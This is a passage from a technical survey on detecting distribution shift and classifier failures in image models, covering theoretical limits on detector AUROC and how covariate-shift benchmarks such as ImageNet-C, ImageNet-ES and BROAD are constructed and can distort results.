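The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the blur example, the set of blurred photographs gives the largest difference, so TV is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

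TV limits the AUROC of every possible detector. At any threshold, a detector accepts some set of inputs. Let t be the share of clean inputs in that set and f the share of shifted inputs. The difference t − f cannot exceed TV, and t cannot exceed 1, so t is at most f + TV or 1, whichever is smaller. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses this inequality to limit what a privacy attack can achieve. AUROC is the area under the curve of t against f. The highest curve that the inequality permits starts at t = TV when f = 0, rises in a straight line to t = 1 when f = 1 − TV, and stays there. It misses only a triangle in the upper left corner, whose two short sides both have length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle's area from 1 gives

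AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) applies the same formula to telling machine-written text from human writing. The limit is 0.595 at TV = 0.1, 0.875 at TV = 0.5 and 0.995 at TV = 0.9. Some pairs of distributions reach this limit, but others fall short. For the blurred photographs, the best possible detector scores every blurred image lower than every sharp one, and its AUROC is 0.55.

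Processing an image can lower the limit but cannot raise it. A feature-based detector cannot distinguish two images with identical features, so the total variation distance (TV) between clean and shifted features is at most the TV between clean and shifted images. The TV between their confidence values is at most the TV between their features. In the two-feature example with d = 3, the TV is 0.87 between clean and shifted inputs but 0 between their confidence values.

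Li and colleagues tried to measure how much of the error in real networks comes from indistinguishable features. They trained a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet photographs and photographs of new classes, which an ordinary detector never sees in training, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. Even for the largest network they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, this error was over 5% on a difficult collection of new classes. "Irreducible" is too strong, because a curved boundary might separate the same features better than the flat one a linear classifier draws. A different network might also keep information that this one discards.

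Failure detection avoids this limit because it doesn't have to distinguish two identical blurred photographs by their origin. It has a limit of the same form, but that limit depends on the total variation distance between correctly and incorrectly classified inputs instead of between clean and shifted ones.

### When the mistakes are harder to find

A severe shift has a total variation (TV) distance close to 1. Pencil sketches, for example, hardly overlap with photographs, so a nearly perfect detector exists, and someone with a few sketches to train on can probably build a good one. The classifier's errors on the sketches may be much harder to find than the sketches themselves.

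A two-class classifier might get 90 of 100 clean inputs right but only 50 of 100 shifted ones, because on those it is guessing, as with the ink-covered lesions. A detector that ranks every clean input above every shifted one has an AUROC of 1 for shift detection. If its scores within each group are random, its AUROC for failure detection, which means separating right answers from wrong ones, is only 0.74. Even if it also caught all ten mistakes on clean inputs, its AUROC for failure detection could be no higher than 0.85, because nothing distinguishes the correct guesses on shifted inputs from the wrong ones.

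*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested a classifier that sorts electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity, into normal and abnormal. Perturbing the recordings reduced accuracy almost to chance. The classifier's confidence, measured by maximum softmax probability (MSP), gave little warning, as the mix of clean and perturbed recordings was similar at low and high confidence. A generative method called SITN was much better at separating them. With accuracy near chance on a two-way decision, the right answers on perturbed recordings must have been largely luck, so telling them from the wrong ones would have been nearly impossible. The shift was therefore easier to detect than the errors, provided the detector didn't rely on the classifier's confidence.

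### Do confidence and feature distance answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think a better scoring formula cannot fix such detectors if the classifier stays the same, because the classifier is trained only to tell the known classes apart. A confidence-based score therefore measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign, and a feature-based score measures how far the input's features are from those seen in training. In their view, neither score measures whether the input comes from another distribution.

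Their simplest experiments use classifiers with two or three classes. One network learned to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. The features it computed for photographs of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because nothing in its training had required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.54. Another network, trained only on automobiles and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks, with confidence values that looked just like those for real trucks. At a larger scale, across 14 ImageNet networks and three collections of images from outside ImageNet's classes, MSP still had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

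Li and colleagues also tried several popular remedies:

- Adding a feature-based score to a confidence-based one helped on some test sets but not consistently.
- Bayesian methods and ensembles, which average over many plausible versions of a network, measure doubt about the network's own parameters. That doubt shrinks as clean training data accumulate, although more photographs of dogs don't make foxes any rarer. In their test, detection got worse with more data.
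- A "none of these" class worked only for inputs resembling its training examples. A network that had learned cups and skyscrapers as "none of these" caught bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice.
- Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees images from an outside collection. It improved detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy on shifted inputs by more than 10%.

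Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, offer an explanation for that loss of accuracy. They proved that

error on shifted inputs ≥ C − √(2(L − log K)) − 2D

where the error is the average classification loss and K is the number of known classes. L is the loss that outlier exposure tries to reduce, measured on new-class inputs. D measures how differently the classifier can behave on shifted and new-class inputs, and C is a constant. L reaches its minimum, log K, when the classifier is completely undecided about every new-class input. The square root is then zero and the lower bound on the error is at its highest. Intuitively, a classifier that has learned to be unsure about foxes will also be less sure about unusual dogs. The bound has no force if D is large, but Zhang and colleagues argue that D is limited in practice because some new-class inputs closely resemble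 shifted ones. They also designed a training method that represents the two kinds of uncertainty separately, and report that it detects new classes well without losing accuracy on shifted inputs. The conflict is therefore a property of common training methods and may not be unavoidable.

When the goal is to flag every shifted input, the side effect of outlier exposure improves the detector by damaging the classifier, which few users would accept. Sketches are easier to flag when the classifier has low confidence on them, and by the mixture formula, lower accuracy on shifted inputs also raises the detector's AUROC.

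The argument shows only that confidence isn't guaranteed to detect OOD inputs, not that it fails to. Whether an input is OOD and whether its prediction is doubtful are different questions, but they often have the same answer. An FPR95 of 66.5% is bad, but chance is 95%, so MSP carries some information about whether an input belongs to a new class. Li and colleagues found that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, even though the classifier's confidence still doesn't directly measure whether an input is OOD.

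Most of their evidence also comes from new classes, so it may not apply to covariate shift. The dogs were hard to detect because training had never required the classifier to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. A sketch of a cat belongs to a class the classifier was trained on, so detecting it depends on whether the classifier's features or confidence respond to the change of style.

One experiment by Li and colleagues does test covariate shift. BART, a language model, had been trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many genres, to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then gave it pairs from SNLI, a similar collection whose sentences come from image captions. The three labels are the same, so only the style and subject matter have changed. Four confidence-based scores had FPR95s between 95.0% and 95.7%, which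 is no better than guessing. The result supports their argument, but the two-feature example explains it equally well. A good classifier should ignore whether a sentence describes a picture, because that has little to do with whether it contradicts another sentence.

The argument is much weaker against failure detection, the goal that Averly and Chao prefer. Whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign is closely related to whether the label is wrong, so confidence is relevant to that goal, even though it misses confident mistakes like the pony.

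## How are covariate-shift benchmarks built?

Most of the experiments described so far tested detectors on new classes. To test a detector on covariate shift, researchers need images of classes the classifier already knows, altered only in appearance. How they make these images, and whether they decide the detector should flag each one, can change a detector's score by tens of percentage points.

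### The recipe

Suppose a researcher wants to test a detector for the classifier of cats, dogs and horses, using sketches as the shifted inputs. Building the benchmark takes five steps.

The researcher starts by choosing a way to change the inputs without changing their correct labels. Whether a change preserves the label can depend on the task. A horse turned upside down is still a horse, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

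The clean and shifted images should cover the same classes in the same proportions. Suppose the clean images show cats, dogs and horses, but the shifted images are sketches of horses only. If the classifier is less confident about horses, maximum softmax probability (MSP) will separate the two groups even if the drawing style has no effect on the score. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Expecting The Unexpected* when they built BROAD, a benchmark for ImageNet classifiers. One of its test sets consists of 2,000 photographs from another collection, CoCo, and covers only 17 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they compared it with clean ImageNet images from those 17 classes alone.

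Benchmark builders next choose which severities to test. They can apply blur and noise at several strengths to find the level at which a detector begins to work. Sketches have no built-in severity scale, though a researcher could sort them from shaded drawings down to stick figures.

The researcher then labels each image by whether the detector should flag it under the chosen goal. The same sketches can be used to test covariate-shift, full-spectrum or failure detection, but for failure detection the researcher first has to run the classifier to find out which sketches it gets wrong.

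Tuning data must be kept separate from test data. Many detectors have adjustable settings, and choosing them on the test images produces higher scores than the detectors would achieve in use. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, criticise earlier work for doing this. Their benchmark reserves 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for tuning, along with 1,763 images of new classes. For covariate shift, holding out images isn't enough. A detector tuned on some blurred photographs and tested on others has been tuned on the same kind of shift it is tested on, so the tuning set needs a different kind of shift from the test set.

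### Computed corruptions

The cheapest way to make shifted images is to alter clean ones with software. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur;
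- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type has five severities, which gives 75 versions of every photograph and 3.75 million images in all. Where possible, the software adds random variation, so each foggy image has different fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich made one extra corruption type for each of the four groups, so researchers can tune on these and keep the main 15 for testing.

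Every corrupted image has a clean version, so the two groups contain the same classes, objects, poses and backgrounds. If a detector scores the groups differently, the corruption must be the cause.

Severity levels are not comparable between corruption types. Fog at level 3 may hide an object that a brightness change at level 3 leaves clear. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this when they grade classifiers by dividing a classifier's total error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50 makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet on brightness changes and 89% as many on frosted glass blur. A detector's AUROC averaged over the 75 settings has no such correction, so it depends on the mix of easy and hard settings.

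CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions as ImageNet-C to the 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 test images. It is much quicker to run than ImageNet-C, but an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), warned that a classifier's robustness on such small images does not predict its robustness on larger ones. Detector results may not carry over to larger images either.

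### New photographs and other styles

Researchers can also collect new images of the same classes. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNet-V2, an attempt to repeat the collection of ImageNet's test images. According to *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022), paid workers looked at candidate pictures for a class and selected those that showed it. The share of workers who selected a picture is its selection frequency. The researchers then assembled three test sets of 10,000 pictures each, ten per class. One was built to match the selection frequencies of the original test images, another contains pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7, and the third contains the pictures with the highest frequencies.

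*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) reports that classifiers' accuracy differs by 14% between the three sets, although all of them come from the same pool of Flickr photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was first measured at 11.7 percentage points below accuracy on the old test images. A later analysis, which the same paper reports, attributed most of that drop to noise in the selection frequencies and put the rest at 3.6 points. A picture that 70% of all workers would select can reach 80% by luck in a small sample, so choosing pictures by their measured frequency lets in some that are harder to recognise than they seem. ImageNet-V2 is a very mild shift, and much of its difficulty comes from having slightly harder examples of the same kind of picture.

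Other collections change the style on purpose. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) describes ImageNet-Sketch as 50,000 black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-R as 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 of them. Neither includes a clean version of each image, and more than the style may differ. For example, a sketch of a dog usually shows the whole animal on blank paper, while a photograph might show only part of the dog, on a sofa. A detector that flags the sketch could be responding to the missing background rather than the style.

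DomainNet (2019) has about 600,000 images of 345 classes in six styles: photographs, paintings, clipart, infographics, sketches and quick doodles. A researcher can train a classifier on any one style and use the other five as shifts. The training and shifted images then share the same classes, although the number of images per class still varies.

### Images that a model gets wrong

ImageNet-A's creators gathered photographs and discarded those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. The dataset contains 7,500 unaltered images from 200 ImageNet classes. *VLM4Cluster* (2026) describes them as naturally occurring examples that standard models often misclassify.

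This kind of selection can make ordinary images look like a severe shift. Suppose a classifier is 94% accurate on its training distribution. A researcher runs it on 100,000 new photographs from that distribution and keeps only the 6,000 it gets wrong. Its accuracy on this collection is zero, although the style, camera and image quality haven't changed. This is technically a covariate shift, because the selection changed how often each kind of input occurs. But a detector that flags these images is detecting the classifier's mistakes, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on sketches.

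ImageNet-A keeps only images that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified, so for that network, covariate shift detection and failure detection should both flag every image. A different network will classify some of them correctly, and only covariate shift detection should flag those.

ImageNet-O is a related collection of images from new classes, selected because they fooled the MSP detector on a ResNet-50. A different detector can therefore beat MSP on it just by making different mistakes. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves ImageNet-O out for this reason, while BROAD includes it among its new classes.

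### Photographing the images again

Software corruptions are applied to a finished photograph. In a real camera, poor light or a bad exposure affects the signal before the image is saved, and later processing cannot restore the lost detail. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) therefore used a camera to make their shifted images, ImageNet-ES (short for "environment and sensor").

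One benchmark was built in a dark room measuring 1.5 by 1.5 by 2 metres, with blackout fabric covering its sides. A 55-inch television displayed the images, and a camera photographed them from a metre away. Two ceiling lamps hung midway between the screen and the lens. A computer controlled everything over Wi-Fi, pausing for a second after each change of camera settings and for ten seconds after each new image.

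Baek and colleagues used 2,000 photographs, ten from each of the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet's files are only 64 pixels wide, so they displayed the full-size originals. They used half for validation and half for testing.

The camera took each photograph with the lamps on and again with the lamps off. In each light it took five shots with automatic exposure, which can choose slightly different settings each time. It then worked through a grid of manual settings for three controls. ISO sets the sensor's sensitivity, shutter speed sets how long light reaches the sensor, and aperture sets how wide the lens opens. The validation half used four values of each, or 64 combinations, and the test half used three of each, or 27:

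- validation: 1,000 images × 2 lights × (5 + 64) shots = 138,000
- test: 1,000 images × 2 lights × (5 + 27) shots = 64,000

There are 202,000 pictures in total. The validation and test halves share no ISO values, so a detector tuned on the validation half is tested only on new manual settings.

The test grid uses ISO values of 250, 2,000 and 16,000, shutter speeds of 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second, and apertures of f/5, f/9 and f/16. Until a picture turns completely black or white, its brightness is proportional to the ISO and exposure time and inversely proportional to the square of the f-number. The brightest combination is therefore about 164,000 times as bright as the darkest (64 × 250 × 10.24). Some captures are ordinary pictures of a dog, and others, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge, have lost the visual features needed to recognise the object. Detector scores for the captures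 ranged from values typical of clean photographs to values typical of new classes.

Three reviewers checked all the captures for cropping errors, missing pictures and mismatched labels, and the team reshot some images. This caught faults in the procedure but left unrecognisable pictures in the dataset. When Baek and colleagues trained classifiers on the captures, they dropped the settings whose pictures differed most from the originals, as measured by LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look.

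A successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, consists of photographs of printed images taken under six lighting conditions. Its test set has 192,000 pictures, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). Prints reflect the room's light, as real objects do, whereas a television emits its own.

But photographing a print or a screen adds its own shift. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 images from ImageNet-ES-Diverse at two sizes and photographed them at two zoom settings, keeping the lighting levels and the camera's exposure options the same. The table shows the average accuracy of 12 classifier configurations on the automatic-exposure shots.

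| | Wide view | Zoomed in |
|---|---|---|
| Small print | 54% | 61% |
| Large print | 86% | 88% |

On the released pictures of the same 20 images, average accuracy was 28%. The comparison with those pictures is rough, because Yuan and colleagues used a different camera, did not match the original lighting, and tested only 20 images. But the difference between small and large prints, 32 points in the wide view and 27 zoomed in, does not come from light or exposure. A detector that flags a picture from such a dataset may therefore be responding to the coarse print instead of the bad light. Photographing the same prints in good light with a good exposure, and using those pictures as the clean data, would separate the two effects.

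*ImageNet-sES* (Kim, Baek and Kim, 2026), a follow-up to ImageNet-ES, uses software instead of a camera to generate shifted images. Kim, Baek and Kim trained a separate CycleGAN for each of the 128 combinations of light and manual settings in the validation half of ImageNet-ES. A CycleGAN is a neural network that learns to translate images from one style to another without matched pairs. Each one learned from 200 photographs and their captures, then translated 800 other photographs, for a total of 102,400 generated images.

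The generated images work well for training. When Kim and colleagues replaced half of a classifier's fine-tuning images with them, its accuracy on the ImageNet-ES test pictures rose from 49.6% to 54.7%, compared with 55.5% when they used real captures. The researchers did not test detectors. Some of the generated images change too little or have distorted colours, and a detector might pick up traces of the generator. A high score on ImageNet-sES therefore would not prove that a detector can recognise a badly exposed photograph.

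### One dataset, opposite verdicts

ImageNet-C appears in both OpenOOD v1.5 and BROAD. The full-spectrum test for ImageNet classifiers in OpenOOD v1.5 combines 45,000 clean photographs with 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, all 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2. The detector should accept all 95,000 and flag only images of new classes, on the reasoning that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a strange-looking dog unknown.

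BROAD uses four of the ImageNet-C corruptions (defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness), all at severity 5, and the detector should flag every corrupted image. Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that when it is hard to make a classifier robust to a change, raising a warning may be easier than giving the right answer. The same image of a dog in severity 5 snow could be in both benchmarks, and flagging it would be correct in BROAD but an error in the other.

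The two tests don't always conflict. A detector that scores clean images highest, shifted images lower and new classes lowest gets an AUROC of 100% on both, because AUROC depends only on the ranking, though it would need a different threshold for each goal. A detector that scores clean images highest, new classes lower and shifted images lowest also gets 100% on BROAD's corruptions, but its full-spectrum AUROC is 47%, the share of clean photographs among the images to accept.

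Full-spectrum scoring also penalizes the detector for flagging many images that the classifier gets wrong. The standard ResNet-50 labels 76.2% of the clean photographs correctly but only 54.4% of the full set of 95,000 clean and shifted images. That implies an accuracy of about 35% on the shifted images, all of which the detector is supposed to accept.

BROAD also scores the corrupted images by error detection, which compares corrupted images the classifier gets wrong with clean images it gets right. This is easier than Averly and Chao's failure detection because it leaves out mistakes on clean images and correct answers on shifted ones. In the ten-image example, it leaves out the confidently mislabelled pony, the slightly blurred dog and the horse in fog. The remaining clean images have higher MSP scores than the remaining shifted ones in 10 of 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. The same scores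 give 79% for failure detection and 72% for shift detection.

### What distorts the results

Severe changes can make an image unrecognisable, so that its original label no longer applies. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C for a different purpose, leaves out severity 5 because it alters the images too drastically, whereas BROAD uses only severity 5. Flagging an image that nobody can recognise is sensible whatever the goal, so a full-spectrum test that requires accepting it penalises good detectors. In a test of covariate shift detection, very severe corruptions are usually easy to tell from clean photographs, so a benchmark made up of them makes detectors look better than they are. Researchers could guard against both problems by asking people to label the shifted images and dropping those they can't name.

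Some mildly shifted images, such as slightly brightened ones and most of ImageNet-V2, could easily have been in the training set. When the shifted and training distributions overlap, even the best possible detector makes mistakes. Severity 1, the mildest level, accounts for 15 of the 75 settings in ImageNet-C. If those images were indistinguishable from clean ones, the best possible detector would score 50% on them and 100% on the rest, for an average of 90%. A reader unaware of this could mistake the missing ten points for a weakness of the detector.

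The clean images can be faulty too. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports that 655 images in the ImageNet validation set, only 1.3% of the total, belong to no ImageNet class. A detector that correctly flags them loses points. ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted copies of each, so a full-spectrum test would wrongly treat about 49,000 corrupted images as belonging to known classes.

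File processing can also reveal which images are shifted. OpenOOD v1.5 excludes two once-popular collections of new-class images, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because resizing left obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. Every corrupted image in ImageNet-C is a lightly compressed JPEG, so an image that should differ from its clean version only in noise also differs in compression. Further processing can also weaken the intended change. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some of the noise, and *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) avoided shrinking ImageNet-C images for this reason. The remedy is to resize and compress the clean images in the same way as the shifted ones.

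Pooling many kinds of shift into one score hides the hard cases. In OpenOOD v1.5, MSP on a ResNet-50 separates clean photographs from the harder new classes with an AUROC of 76.0%. In the full-spectrum version it gets 60.8%, which seems poor but better than chance. But that score averages over 45,000 clean and 50,000 shifted images. By the same arithmetic as the mixture formula,

0.474 × 76.0% + 0.526 × AUROC(shifted against new classes) = 60.8%

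so the AUROC for the shifted images alone is about 47%. MSP is slightly worse than a coin toss at telling a shifted image of a known class from an image of a new one. The 47% is itself an average dominated by ImageNet-R, which supplies three in five of the shifted images, while each of the 75 settings in ImageNet-C contributes only about 133.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort test images into a grid instead of pooling them. They use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to split each image's features into a content part and a style part. An image's distance from the nearest ImageNet image in content sets its level of semantic shift, and its distance in style sets its level of covariate shift, with eight levels of each. The images come mainly from classes outside ImageNet, so the grid shows how style affects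 the detection of new classes. MSP's AUROC fell by about two points with each level of covariate shift. The grid depends on how well CLIP separates content from style, and some of the 64 cells contained too few images to test.

A benchmark can also be wrong about which images are shifted for a particular classifier. A sketch is a shifted input for a classifier trained only on ImageNet photographs, but probably not for CLIP, which learned from about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Sketches, cartoons and blurred snapshots are common there, and CLIP may even have trained on some of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, which came from web searches. OpenOOD v1.5 tests CLIP on the same image sets as ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and notes that CLIP's training data are an exception to the usual rule. If a detector built on CLIP doesn't flag a sketch, that may be the correct result, because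 CLIP's training data probably included sketches.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale when engineers train a classifier on blurred or noisy copies of its training images. Blur is then part of the training distribution, so a test that counts blurred photographs as shifted is wrong for that classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to state whether they trained on the ImageNet-C corruptions. Nobody can answer this completely for models trained on web data, because the training sets are too large to check by hand. New captures like those in ImageNet-ES help a little, since a picture taken after a model was trained cannot have been in its training data. But the web contains many badly exposed photographs, and the model may have trained on similar ones.

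## What do detectors miss when they must reject every shifted image?

Averly and Chao used the same classifiers and shifted images to test detectors on two goals, flagging every shifted image and flagging only those the classifier got wrong. The clean images were ImageNet validation photographs. The shifted ones came from ImageNet-V2 (the version with selection frequencies of at least 0.7), ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The last two cover only 200 classes, so Averly and Chao compared those images with clean photographs from the same 200.

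They used six main classifiers. Three were ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers, and a fourth was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe. The fifth was ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. These five were trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The sixth was a CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 and not trained on those labelled photographs. It compares an image with a short text for each class and picks the class whose text fits best. They later added larger CLIP models.

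None of the five detectors tested requires retraining the classifier. MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score use only the logits. GradNorm measures how much the last layer's weights would change if the network were trained towards equal class probabilities. This change tends to be larger for familiar inputs. ViM subtracts from the energy score a penalty for any part of the image's features that lies outside the directions in which training features mostly vary.

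### Flagging every shifted image

For the stricter goal, Averly and Chao report results only for MSP, with the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images. Each cell in the table gives the classifier's accuracy on the shifted images, followed by the share of those images that the detector accepts. A detector that guessed at random would accept 95% of them.

| Shifted images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
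|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4% / 93.9% | 77.4% / 94.2% | 59.5% / 95.4% | 75.8% / 94.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% / 65.7% | 29.4% / 60.1% | 35.5% / 78.4% | 59.6% / 87.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% / 71.6% | 44.0% / 54.2% | 60.6% / 92.3% | 87.7% / 96.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% / 81.5% | 20.8% / 60.3% | 22.8% / 89.5% | 70.7% / 91.2% |

MSP is barely better than guessing on ImageNet-V2, whichever classifier it uses. With ResNet-50, it flags 6.1% of the ImageNet-V2 photographs and 5% of the clean ones. It does better on sketches, but still accepts about two in three. ResNet-50 labels 24.1% of the sketches correctly, so at least 41 of every 100 sketches are mislabelled and accepted.

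The detector accepts the largest share of shifted images, 96.1%, with CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-R. As covariate shift detection, this is slightly worse than chance. But CLIP classifies 87.7% of the ImageNet-R images correctly, so accepting all of them would let through only about 12 mistakes per 100. The detector misses more shifted images with CLIP than with ResNet-50, but far fewer of the missed images are misclassified.

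Averly and Chao conclude that shifted images become harder to reject as the classifier becomes more robust. Their CLIP results on sketches support this. Accuracy rises from 35.5% for the smallest model to 59.6% for the largest, and the share of sketches accepted rises from 78.4% to 87.4%. The mixture formula predicts this rise in acceptance, because correct answers tend to have high confidence.

The classifiers trained on ImageNet show the opposite pattern on ImageNet-R. ResNet-18 is 33.1% accurate and MSP accepts 84.5% of the images, while ViT-B/16 is 44.0% accurate and MSP accepts only 54.2%, so accuracy doesn't determine how hard the shift is to detect. Changing the classifier also changes the scores of its right and wrong answers, which can outweigh the effect of having more right answers. CLIP is also a special case because sketches and cartoons may not be shifted inputs for it.

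Other detectors have the same difficulty as MSP. In 2026, Gabetni and colleagues tested 14 OOD detectors on covariate shift, using both ResNets and transformers. Detectors based on logits were the weakest, and those that also used features were only slightly better. A simple nearest-neighbour baseline on ResNet-50 features had an AUROC of 50% on ImageNet-V2, 70% on ImageNet-R and 78% on ImageNet-C.

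### Flagging only the mistakes

For model-specific detection, Averly and Chao use their higher threshold, which accepts 95% of correctly labelled clean images. They then grade each detector on the shifted images alone, using the F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted images that the classifier labelled correctly, with recall, the share of correctly labelled images that the detector accepts:

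F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of 1,000 sketches, ResNet-50 labels 241 correctly and 759 wrongly. At the new threshold, MSP accepts 193 of the correct labels and 259 of the wrong ones. Precision is 193/452, or 43%, recall is 80%, and F1 is 56%. MSP now rejects two in three wrong labels, but also one in five correct ones.

F1 generally rises with the classifier's accuracy on the shifted images, but it would rise even if the detector accepted every image. The rise therefore does not by itself show that improving a classifier also makes its remaining mistakes easier to detect, which is how Averly and Chao interpret it. A detector that accepts every image has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the accuracy a, so its F1 is 2a/(1 + a). For ResNet-50, that is 39% on sketches and 84% on ImageNet-V2. MSP's F1 on ImageNet-V2 is 86.6%, less than three points better than accepting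 everything.

The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers don't have this problem. On sketches, F1 rises from 51.5% with ResNet-18 to 60.1% with ResNet-152, but the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted falls slightly, from 47 to 46 percentage points. On ImageNet-R, the gap grows with accuracy among the classifiers trained on ImageNet, from 41 points with ResNet-18 to 62 with ViT-B/16. But CLIP ResNet-50 has the highest F1 of the six, 80.3%, mainly because it makes fewer mistakes. MSP accepts 62% of those mistakes, a higher share than for any other classifier.

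MSP has the highest F1 of the five detectors in 16 of the 23 combinations of classifier and dataset where the classifier gets at least some images right. The main exception is sketches, where the maximum logit leads for four of the six classifiers.

### Comparing the two goals on one scale

The FPR95 figures for the stricter goal cannot be compared with the F1 scores for the weaker one. FPR95 measures how well a detector separates clean images from shifted ones, whereas F1 measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones among the shifted images. F1 also depends on how many of those answers are right.

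The detailed acceptance rates allow a more direct comparison. For each goal, the table shows the percentage of inputs the detector accepts among those it should accept, minus the percentage it accepts among those it should flag. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 100. The figures are for ResNet-50 on equal numbers of clean and shifted images, using the threshold that accepts 95% of correctly labelled clean images.

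| Shifted images | Detector | Flag every shifted image | Flag every mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | MSP | 2 | 34 |
| ImageNet-V2 | ViM | 1 | 15 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | MSP | 42 | 51 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ViM | 62 | 55 |

On ImageNet-V2, flagging every shifted image is much harder than flagging only the mistakes. The new photographs look so much like the old ones that neither MSP nor ViM can tell them apart, but MSP still finds some of the mistakes. On sketches, MSP flags mistakes more easily than it flags the shift, while ViM flags the shift more easily than mistakes.

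ViM accepts 29% of the sketches, while MSP accepts 45%. ViM also rejects more than a third of the sketches that ResNet-50 labels correctly. Those rejections are successes if the goal is to flag every shifted input, but false alarms if the goal is to flag only the predictions that cannot be trusted. Because three in four sketches are mislabelled, a detector that only recognises sketches will also catch many mistakes. These figures use a single threshold, and a different one could change the comparison, especially where the differences are small.

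Averly and Chao's strict test covers MSP alone, so it understates what other detectors can do on sketches. But their results show that the weaker goal is also far from solved, since MSP still accepts a third of the sketches that ResNet-50 mislabels. *TrustLoRA* (2025), which proposes a method for failure detection on a mixture of shifted inputs and new classes, also describes failure detection as quite difficult under covariate shift.

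### ImageNet-A and confident mistakes

ResNet-50 misclassifies every image in ImageNet-A, so both goals require flagging all of them. MSP still accepts 81.5% at the usual threshold and 61% at the stricter one. Apart from the effect of the stricter threshold, flagging only wrong predictions is no easier here than flagging every shifted image. Every detector's F1 is zero because there are no correct predictions to accept.

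The result reflects how the images were chosen more than how confidence performs in general. According to Averly and Chao, ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 labelled wrongly with high confidence. MSP measures the confidence of a ResNet-50 on those images, so it is bound to do badly. With ViT-B/16, which was not used to select the images, MSP accepts 40% of the mistakes on ImageNet-A.

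Even with ResNet-50, the maximum logit accepts only 27.5% of these images at the stricter threshold. An image can have a high softmax probability without a high logit, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 4, 0 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 14, 10 and 10. ImageNet-A therefore shows that MSP misses confident mistakes, but not that the classifier's outputs contain no information about them.

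### Pictures taken with the wrong camera settings

In 2024, Baek and colleagues tested the detectors MSP, ViM, ODIN, ReAct and ASH on the camera pictures in ImageNet-ES. Their main classifier was EfficientNet-B0, a small network fine-tuned to recognise the dataset's 200 classes. ODIN refines MSP by softening the probabilities and slightly altering the input before scoring it. ReAct caps unusually large internal activations, and ASH removes most of the activations and adjusts the rest.

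Clean photographs had clearly different scores from textures outside the known classes, but the scores of the ImageNet-ES pictures were spread across the whole range. Treating those pictures all as in-distribution or all as OOD therefore leads to many errors at any threshold.

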